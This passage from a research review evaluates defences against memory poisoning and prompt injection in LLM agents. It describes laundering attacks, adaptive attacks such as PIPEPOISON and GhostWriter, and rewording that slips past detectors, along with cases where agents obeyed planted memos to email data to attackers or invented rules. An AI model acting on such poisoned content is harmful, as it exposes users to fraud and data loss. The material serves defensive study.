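- Summaries: the agent rewrites a malicious web page in its own words and saves the result as its own note.
- Trusted tools: a tool that the system trusts returns text that the attacker supplied, such as a customer database repeating what a customer typed into a form.
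- False corroboration: the attacker plants several entries that make the same claim, so that they seem to confirm each other.

Ouyang and Hou point out that the laundered note is a genuine summary by the agent's own model, and without a record of its origin, nothing distinguishes it from a harmless summary. Their system, MemLineage, therefore traces each note back to the entries that influenced it. Louck argues that attackers can target this trace too. If an attacker can hide the link between the web page and the note, and the system trusts notes with no clear history, it will trust the note.

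Distrusting such notes doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Louck's test of a simplified system of this kind, the stricter rule cut the success rate of laundering through summaries from 78% to 0%. Laundering through trusted tools still worked 74% of the time, because the link to the trusted tool was real. The rule also blocked every legitimate action that relied on an entry with an unclear history.

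### Origin-bound authority

Louck's solution is origin-bound authority, in which an entry's power to cause an action depends on where its content first came from. Rewriting the entry can't increase that power. Software outside the language model records the origin when the agent writes the entry. Content from the user or a trusted tool may cause actions. The agent's own notes may inform its answers. Outside content may not do either on its own authority, but the agent can still show it to the user with its source.

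As in FIDES, anything derived from outside content keeps its label, but here the labels last between sessions and a fixed rule governs when trust can be raised. An action based on outside content can go ahead if two independent trusted sources, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, confirm the value it uses. Otherwise the user has to approve that exact action, and the approval works only once. Ten copies of an attacker's claim don't count as confirmation, because none of them comes from a trusted source.

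Louck states three theorems about a small model of such a memory. The model has three memory slots, runs for up to two sessions, and requires two confirming sources. It counts as secure if outside content never causes a consequential action without confirmation or approval.

1. A system that decides by an entry's content, or by a history that can be inferred from its content, is not secure. The checking software found an attack in three steps: write outside content, paraphrase it, act on it.
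2. A system that doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing is not secure.
3. A system with origin-bound authority and the confirmation rule is secure in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

The first theorem proves that an attack exists, but not how often it succeeds. A separate test with three models gives some idea of the rate. When a language model judged content leniently enough to allow every legitimate action, it also let 25.9% of laundered attacks succeed. When it was strict enough to bring that below 5%, it allowed only 33.3% of legitimate actions.

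The third theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the rule for allowing an action is almost the same as the definition of security. The proof is still useful because it shows that paraphrasing, repetition and waiting for a later session don't get around the rule. Software checked the small model exhaustively and confirmed that no single step can break the security condition. Louck argues by hand that the result extends to a memory of any size. Jiang and colleagues checked PerMIT's theorems with a different kind of tool, the proof assistant Lean, but they too rely on an argument by hand, in their case that the formal model matches the system they describe.

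Proofs of this kind don't cover wrong labels. For example, a system that labels text by channel would label text from a "Summarize with AI" button as the user's. The system also has to identify which stored value an action used. Louck acknowledges that an agent could assemble a payment address from several untrusted fragments in its context without the system detecting it.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) also points out that messages can be missing, repeated or out of order even when each one present has a correct label. Suppose a user asks for a payment and then cancels it, but the agent's summary of the session omits the cancellation. The remaining request did come from the user, so checking only its origin would allow the payment.

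### Zero attacks at full utility

Louck used eight models to compare origin-bound authority with simplified versions of other defences. The "labels within a session" row represents designs like CaMeL and FIDES, on the assumption that they treat everything in memory as clean.

| Defence | Direct attacks succeeding | Laundered attacks succeeding | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
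|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracing history | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within a session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority stopped all 192 direct attacks and all 192 attempts at each kind of laundering, so its true failure rate for each is probably no more than about 2%. It also stopped every attack when the memory system was Mem0, where 50.0% of attacks succeeded without the defense. Louck's software kept the labels in a separate record, so they survived when Mem0 merged entries.

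The claim of full utility rests on the column for confirmed actions, which are legitimate actions based on outside information that trusted sources had already confirmed. Every defence in the table scored 100% on these, as did the undefended agent. The measure therefore shows that a defence doesn't block everything, but it can't show which defence is more useful.

The last column is closer to the case of the supplier who emails a new account number. The undefended agent made all such payments by itself, and the protected one made none without asking the user. Louck reasonably regards asking for confirmation as the right response to possible fraud, but it burdens the user. The size of that burden depends on how often two independent trusted sources are available, which Louck did not measure. In another set of tests, removing the confirmation rule lowered task success from 96% to 77%, so about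 a fifth of the tasks depended on confirmations that the benchmark supplied.

Utility here also does not include the accuracy of the agent's answers. Louck excludes false answers from the guarantee and reports that they remained common under every defence.

The confirming sources have to be independent. No attacks succeeded when an attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% did when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to 0%, but an action supported by only two honest sources would then need the user's approval.

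### Answering by majority

Checking whether memories agree doesn't require trusted sources, but it does require several memories that bear on the same question. The idea comes from work on RAG. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have a model answer separately from each retrieved passage, or from small groups of passages, and then combine the answers. A malicious passage can corrupt the answer from its own group but can't influence how the model reads passages in other groups.

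This separation makes a guarantee possible. Suppose each passage gets one vote, the honest passages give N₁ votes to the leading answer and N₂ to the runner-up, and the attacker adds at most k′ passages. The attacker can give the runner-up no more than k′ extra votes, so the leading answer wins whenever

N₁ − N₂ > k′

The guarantee holds whatever the malicious passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For free-text answers, the system counts keywords instead of whole answers, so that "Everest" and "Mount Everest" count as the same vote. On one set of questions, the defended system answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer during an attack for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack, but had no guarantee for any question. The tests mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten.

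*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for agreement in another way. It uses a model to find pairs of documents that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set with no contradictions.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent's memories. For each retrieved memory, the agent's model explains how it bears on the user's request, and the system reduces this explanation to a chain of steps. The system then drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. For example, a memory that urgent-looking emails deserve priority seems sensible by itself, but when a phishing email arrives, it leads to a different conclusion than the agent's other memories do. The system saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks later plans against it.

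In tests with an agent that handles health records, A-MemGuard cut the success rate of poisoning at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The end-to-end success rate fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. When an attacker poisoned the memory through ordinary queries, A-MemGuard cut the success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. Without an attack, using GPT-4o-mini and one retriever, A-MemGuard lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 71.3% on health records but raised it from 63.0% to 76.7% on general questions.

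Retrieving more memories made this defence stronger. As the number rose from two to eight, end-to-end attack success fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%. In memory systems without a vote, retrieving more memories had usually helped the attacker. The difference makes sense if the extra memories are mostly benign and relevant, as Wei and colleagues assume.

### A vote among ten entries

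That assumption fails for much of what makes a personal memory useful. Suppose a search returns ten entries and the model answers from each one separately. The system then takes the most common answer, ignoring entries that don't address the question. The table shows three kinds of fact.

| Fact | Correct entries | Honest but outdated entries | Entries with no answer | Poisoned entries | Result |
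|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated often | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Correct, 7 to 2 |
| Stated once | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | Attacker's answer, 2 to 1 |
| Changed recently | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Outdated answer, 6 to 1 |

The first fact might be the city where the user works, which comes up in many conversations. The honest lead of seven votes is greater than the attacker's two, so the guarantee applies. The second might be the user's allergy to a drug, mentioned only once, a year ago. Two poisoned entries outvote it, and even one would produce a tie. In a tie, swapping the true and false entries leaves the count unchanged, so counting can't show which is right.

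If the system counted "no answer" as a vote, it would stop the attacker in the second case by seven votes to two, but it would also forget the allergy. The third case has no attacker. The user has moved house, and voting makes the system treat the new address as the anomaly.

Facts stated only once are common in tests of memory. By Karunanidhi's count, 156 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval depend on a single session, and another 78 depend on a fact that has changed. A single session may still repeat a fact several times. The poisoning test planted three false entries per question, so if the true fact had been stated once, the attacker would have won a vote three to one.

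Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and that otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. Honest pages on a popular question usually outnumber the attacker's in web search, but an agent's memory may contain only one honest entry. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the consensus check when there is just one record, because there is nothing to compare it with.

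### Voting with persistent memory

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) offers a guarantee designed for persistent memory. Its system first signs every entry the agent writes and ignores unsigned ones. This stopped every attack by someone who could write to the database but didn't have the signing key. It doesn't stop poisoned content that the agent saves from an email, because the agent signs whatever it writes.

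For that, the system retrieves 20 signed entries, draws five of them at random, and answers from those five. It does this five times, and a language model sorts the answers into correct, malicious and neither before the system takes the most common category. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each draw has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of including it. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is

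10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack can succeed at most 10.4% of the time. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0%, compared with at least 93% for attacks on undefended agents in the main tests. The limit rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and 68.4% with three. In a small store with ten honest entries and three poisoned ones, attacks succeeded 92.7% of the time.

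But the same calculation applies to a true fact. If it appears in only one of the 20 entries, it will be in most of the draws only 10.4% of the time, and the agent will usually reply that it doesn't know. Sharma found a much smaller loss, with accuracy on ordinary questions falling from 90% to 85%, perhaps because several entries bore on each question. Accuracy would probably fall far more if the memory stated each fact only once.

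Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which compares the agent's answer with the one it would give without memory and uses the no-memory answer if they disagree. Attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time. The questions were about a fictional company's internal policies, which the model couldn't know without its memory, so the check always flagged the false policies. It would presumably flag the true ones too, and an agent that ignored those would get little from its memory.

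Poisoned memories that agree with each other can also be harder to remove afterwards. *MemAudit* (2026) searches a memory for entries with an unusual influence on the agent. It stopped the attack completely when 10% or 15% of the entries were poisoned. At 25%, attacks succeeded 40–70% of the time, depending on the model, because removing one poisoned entry left others that supported the same behaviour.

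Agreement among memories may even be a warning sign. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for coordinated poisoning in entries' metadata, the information recorded about each entry apart from its content. Three memories with the same claim are good evidence if they come from the user, a bank and a supplier register, but much weaker evidence if they all arrived from one new sender within a minute.

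A vote therefore needs reliable records of origin, so that it counts independent sources instead of entries and the sender of three emails gets only one vote. Origin can also protect a fact stated once, such as the allergy, if the user typed it. Origin and voting together still can't settle a claim that one outsider makes once, like the supplier's new account number. The agent has to check that claim with the user or a source outside its memory.

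## What defences cost in ordinary use and whether they withstand adaptive attackers

A defence allows memory to be more useful without making an agent easier to exploit only if it does little harm to ordinary use and still works after attackers adapt to it. Either condition is easy to meet on its own, the first by letting every entry into memory and the second by storing nothing.

Suppose a defence lowers an agent's usefulness by c and the attack success rate by b. Let x again be the frequency of attacks times the damage each successful one does, in units of a perfect assistant's value. The defence is worth having when bx > c, or x > c/b, so errors in estimating c and b multiply. With c = 0.02 and b = 0.60, the threshold for x is 0.033. If attackers adapt and b falls to 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.20. If c is also 0.04, the threshold is 0.40, twelve times the first estimate.

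### The cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so users experience a defence's drawbacks far more often than its benefits. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured those drawbacks for four simple defences without running any attack. The agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Mem0 as its memory, read the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations and then answered questions about them. Bhowmik ran every condition three times and changed only the defence.

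Two of the defences don't need a model. Sanitisation blocks any turn that contains a typical injection phrase, and the provenance check blocks any turn that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection has the agent's own model check whether each turn looks suspicious before Mem0 extracts facts from it. The reranker works after retrieval, showing the model each memory separately and dropping any it flags as untrustworthy.

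| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | How often it fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 points | 0% | Never |
| Provenance check | +0.8 points | 0% | Never |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of retrieved memories |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a drop of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The gains of 4.7 points are probably not real. Anomaly detection blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed the facts that Mem0 extracted afterwards, and differences between memory stores can change accuracy a lot. On one conversation, accuracy rose by 9 points with the provenance check, even though the check had blocked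 nothing.

LoCoMo barely tested sanitisation and the provenance check. It doesn't record where each turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's. In an agent that reads email, the same provenance check would block every email, including the useful ones. Karunanidhi's experiment with answers marked untrusted is a better guide to how harmful that blocking could be.

The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and they found grounds for withholding only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question. But the agent went from a correct answer without the reranker to a wrong answer with it in only three of those 26 cases, perhaps because the other retrieved memories often contained enough to answer. Other memories would not supply a fact stated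 only once, such as a drug allergy.

Bhowmik suggests showing the reranker the user's question and the turn that each memory came from, but hasn't tested this. An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the runs with the reranker had used a different model from the runs without it, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

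Defences that barely affect performance in conversation may impair agents that read files and emails. Bhowmik notes that on AgentDojo, an injection detector cut GPT-4o's success rate on tasks without an attack from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Screening what the agent stores and retrieves

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured both usefulness and attack success for a defence called AM-Sentry in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches an office assistant as an email or calendar invitation. The attacker has no direct access to the assistant or its memory, but can tailor the message to resemble requests the user is likely to make. The test covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the agents stored the malicious content in about 98% of attempts, and on average it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

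AM-Sentry combines a storage policy with an optional retrieval screen. The loosest policy, S1, asks a language model whether an entry is likely to be useful. Under S2, the model gives the entry scores from 0 to 1 for its origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and future usefulness (u). The system stores the entry only if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. An instruction from an untrusted email (origin score 0.2) scores 0.8 on the second test and fails. A false contact address from the same email scores 0.08 and passes. A false fact passes whatever its source, so S2 can reject it only by judging it useless or unreliable. Torres and colleagues describe, among other attacks, an email announcing a colleague's new address, which the second test treats as almost harmless.

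Under the strictest policy, S3, a model scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. The retrieval screen removes memories that are irrelevant or contradict trusted information, as well as instructions and unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

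To measure usefulness, Torres and colleagues gave each agent a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested its recall and its use of tools. Some of the events changed earlier plans, which is a useful test because a poorly designed filter could reject a legitimate change as a contradiction. The table shows how much poison got into memory with the three larger models and how useful the agents remained with A-MEM. F1 measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

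| Configuration | Poison stored | Usefulness compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | From about 80% with DeepSeek to nearly all with Gemini | Similar answers, but less accurate tool use with GPT-5.4-mini |
| S2 | Mostly 70% or more | Similar, and sometimes better when a model graded the answers |
| S3 | 15% on average | F1 lower by up to 0.04 |
| Any policy with the retrieval screen | Same as for the policy alone | F1 lower by up to 0.04 |

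With S3 and the retrieval screen together, fewer than 12% of attacks on these models achieved their goal. That is a large improvement for a small loss, although ExpeL, a system that stores successful action plans, became less useful as the policy got stricter.

The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, was poor at telling malicious entries from honest ones. Under S1 it rejected both, so it kept out some poison mainly by storing less of everything. S2 let in more of both. Under S3 the agents stored 77% of the poison, and attacks still succeeded 20% of the time after the retrieval screen was added. Anyone who used AM-Sentry with a small model to save money might lose both usefulness and protection.

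Torres and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not know about AM-Sentry. The attackers tuned their messages for retrieval, but not to pass the policy's checks. A model assigns the scores, including the one for origin, so an attacker who knew the checklist could write a message to score well on it.

The test may also understate how much defences impair some assistants in ordinary use. All five published examples of honest events come from inside the company, while the published attack comes from an outside firm. If the rest of the week was similar, an assistant could have distrusted outsiders in this test with almost no loss of usefulness. An assistant that has to learn from suppliers would lose much more.

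### What an attack can do without adapting

An attacker who knows about a defence can still use an attack not designed to get past it, so the success of such an attack is strong evidence against the defence. A defence that stops this kind of attack may still fail against one designed to get past it.

Zang, Wang and colleagues provide more conclusive evidence. Their attack, PIPEPOISON, starts with text that a tool might return, such as a web page. The attacker runs the text through local copies of several memory systems and revises it depending on whether it failed to be stored, retrieved or used. Across 12 undefended combinations of memory system and agent framework, PIPEPOISON succeeded 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.0% for an adapted version of GhostWriter. AM-Sentry was tested in a different set-up, and researchers may not tune a rival's attack as carefully as their own.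 Even so, AM-Sentry probably hasn't faced the strongest attack available.

The researchers then used the same texts, unchanged, against eight defences. The ranges cover four combinations of memory system, agent framework and models.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 67–73% |
| Perplexity filter | Little change |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 59–63% |
| GPT-5.4 looking for memory manipulation | 51–57% |
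| System prompt telling the agent to distrust memories | 53–61% |
| A-MemGuard | 51–57% |
| Labelling memories from tools as untrusted | 51–56% |
| Reconciling memories that conflict | 41–48% |
| Ranking older memories lower, after 100 more sessions | 49–66% |

Reconciling conflicting memories, the most effective measure, is mainly meant to keep memory accurate. This fits the earlier finding that memory systems' own updating processes lower attack success, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But like voting among memories, reconciliation needs a legitimate entry that contradicts the poisoned one, and it may have trouble with genuine changes of plan.

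The origin labels did little because they relied on the model to give labelled memories less weight. Information-flow control would enforce the same labels outside the model, but it wouldn't stop attacks that only plant a false belief, such as the wrong party budget in one PIPEPOISON example.

Zang, Wang and colleagues did not report how any of the eight defences affected ordinary use, so their results cover only half of the question.

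### Attacks revised to beat the defence

Rewording an attack can be enough to get it past a filter. When Torres and colleagues tried the PromptArmor detector on GhostWriter, it caught 85% of the messages written as instructions but only 6% of those written as polite information. Neither version was designed to evade PromptArmor, but an attacker trying to do so could choose the second.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who deliberately adapts. The attacker controls a document or web page that the user shows to an assistant, and tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. The attack uses one template that works with many documents and false memories. The tests covered 500 attempts to influence the assistant's answers and 200 to influence its actions.

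The models differed most in what they stored. When the assistant managed its own memory and had no added defence, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to influence its answers and 91.5% of those meant to influence its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. On later requests about a related subject, the assistant retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. In related agent tasks, the models did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. The detailed results in *Hidden in Memory* show that this range applies to false memories that were both stored and retrieved, although the conference abstract gives it as a share of successful injections.

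When another model chose which memories to retrieve, attacks on actions succeeded end to end 3–66% of the time for related requests, depending on the assistant's model, and attacks on answers succeeded 41–74% of the time. For unrelated requests, the success rate was at most 5% with this kind of retrieval, but it reached 11% when the system loaded every memory and an estimated 27.5% when it searched by similarity.

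Pulipaka and colleagues then added four defences to the prompt: a plain warning not to save memories from external content, a warning improved by automated search, markers around untrusted documents, and the markers plus the plain warning. They tried the original attack against each defence, then searched for a new attack, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table shows write success for attacks on the assistant's answers, before and after this adaptation.

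| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Improved warning | Markers | Markers and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
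| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

The improved warning seemed to work for all six models against the original attack. After the attack was adapted, the warning failed for Kimi nearly two-thirds of the time and for DeepSeek about a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that testing a defence only against a fixed attack can make it look much better than it is.

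For every model except DeepSeek, at least one defence kept write success below 4% against both the original and adapted attacks, so a developer could choose a defence to suit the model. But for several combinations of model and defence, the adapted attack did worse than the original. The search therefore didn't always find the best attack, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

### Utility tests that can't detect the cost

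To check whether the warnings interfered with normal use, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something about the user. Across the two warnings and six models, the models used the memory tool 99.9% of the time and stored the right content 95.1% of the time. The researchers did not run the same requests without a defence, so the remaining 4.9% can't be attributed to the warnings.

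A bigger problem is that all 70 requests explicitly ask for a save, which is the only case the improved warning permits. An assistant that obeyed the warning would stop saving preferences that the user mentions in passing, and would save nothing from an email unless the user told it to. Those losses may be acceptable, but this test can't measure them.

The study also tested a scanner that reads each document before the assistant does. The best version flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the harmless ones. However, the poison came from 20 fixed templates, and no attacker revised it to get past the scanner.

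Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, reports an even more striking case of a defence that seems not to impair ordinary use. The attacker plants a false compliance memo in a company's document store. In the first session, the user asks the agent to find and save compliance rules, and it saves the attacker's. In a later session, the user asks it to review the stored policies and draft an email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends sensitive information to the attacker.

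Leong tested six defences on nine open models, with 40 attacks for each combination. The attack succeeded 88.6% of the time without a defence. Two filters examined only the user's messages, so they never saw the memo. Two others examined the retrieved documents but let the memo through every time. A warning in the system prompt lowered attack success to 77.8%, and a defence called Memory Sandbox lowered it to 11.1%.

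Memory Sandbox removes the tool that reads stored values during the later session, so the agent can list the names of its memories but not read their contents. Agents with this defence still completed 100% of ordinary tasks, which Leong describes as zero utility cost. But an agent that can't read its memories gets almost no use from them, so those tasks can't have depended on the stored values. When attacked, two of the models invented harmless email rules to replace the ones they couldn't read. A user who relied on a real rule might also have got an invented one.

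### A defence that made one model vulnerable

Memory Sandbox's average attack success rate of 11.1% comes entirely from one of the nine models, QwQ-32B, against which every attack succeeded with the defence on. Without the defence, attacks on QwQ-32B had failed. The model read the false rule from memory and put the attacker's address in a draft, but didn't send the email because the user had asked only for a draft. When the defence blocked the memory, the model found the original memo in the document store, treated it as an official company instruction and sent the email.

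Leong concludes that developers should check how a particular model resists an attack before removing one of its tools. That seems right, though QwQ-32B's resistance was already fragile. In an earlier screening with a larger context window and no defence, it carried out the attack every time.

The 40 runs for each model also provide less evidence than 40 independent tests would. Leong used a single malicious document and set the models to give nearly deterministic answers, so repeated runs were almost identical. The result is better read as eight models protected and one harmed than as a precise 11.1% risk. A developer who switched on Memory Sandbox because of the average could have raised their own agent's risk from 0% to 100%.

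### One defence, both measurements

The five studies measured different halves of the problem, and sometimes only part of a half.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Attack adapted to the defence? | Measure of usefulness | Cost found | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhowmik | No attack | Not tested | Accuracy on LoCoMo | None detected, within 2.4–4.6 points; up to 4.5% more tokens | Not measured |
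| Torres and colleagues | Send an email or invitation | No | Recall and tool use in a simulated week | F1 mostly lower by up to 0.04; more harm with Llama | Under 12% at the strictest setting; 20% with Llama |
| Zang, Wang and colleagues | Publish text that a tool returns | No | None for the defences | Not measured | 41–66% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Control a document the user shares | Yes | Direct requests to save a fact | 95.1% stored correctly, with no undefended comparison | 0–98.8% written after adaptation, by model and defence |
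| Leong | Plant a document in the agent's document store | No | Tasks that don't need stored values | None found | With Memory Sandbox, 0% on eight models and 100% on one |

None of these studies tested the same defence both against an attack revised to get past it and on ordinary work it might disrupt. Trojan Hippo Bench, by Das and colleagues, came closer, but it has no tasks that need a fact found only in an email. MemoryDojo's optimised attacks targeted memory systems, not added defences.

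AM-Sentry's strictest setting would be a good one to test in the missing experiment. The agent should work for someone whose suppliers sometimes send real changes of address or price, and the attacker's false changes should arrive by the same route and in the same style. The attacker should know how the defence works and get a fixed number of attempts to revise each message. Researchers should count an attack as successful if either the original or the revised version works. They should also record how often the agent stores and correctly uses the honest changes, how often it asks the user for help, and how both results vary between models.

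The experiment would have to be larger than most of those in the table. In Bhowmik's study, the reranker changed the result on 10 of 200 questions, improving six and worsening four. At that rate, measuring a defence's effect on ordinary performance to within one percentage point either way would take about 1,900 independent questions. For security, 300 independent attempts without a success would put the true success rate of the attack tested below about 1%, but would not measure the risk from untried attacks.
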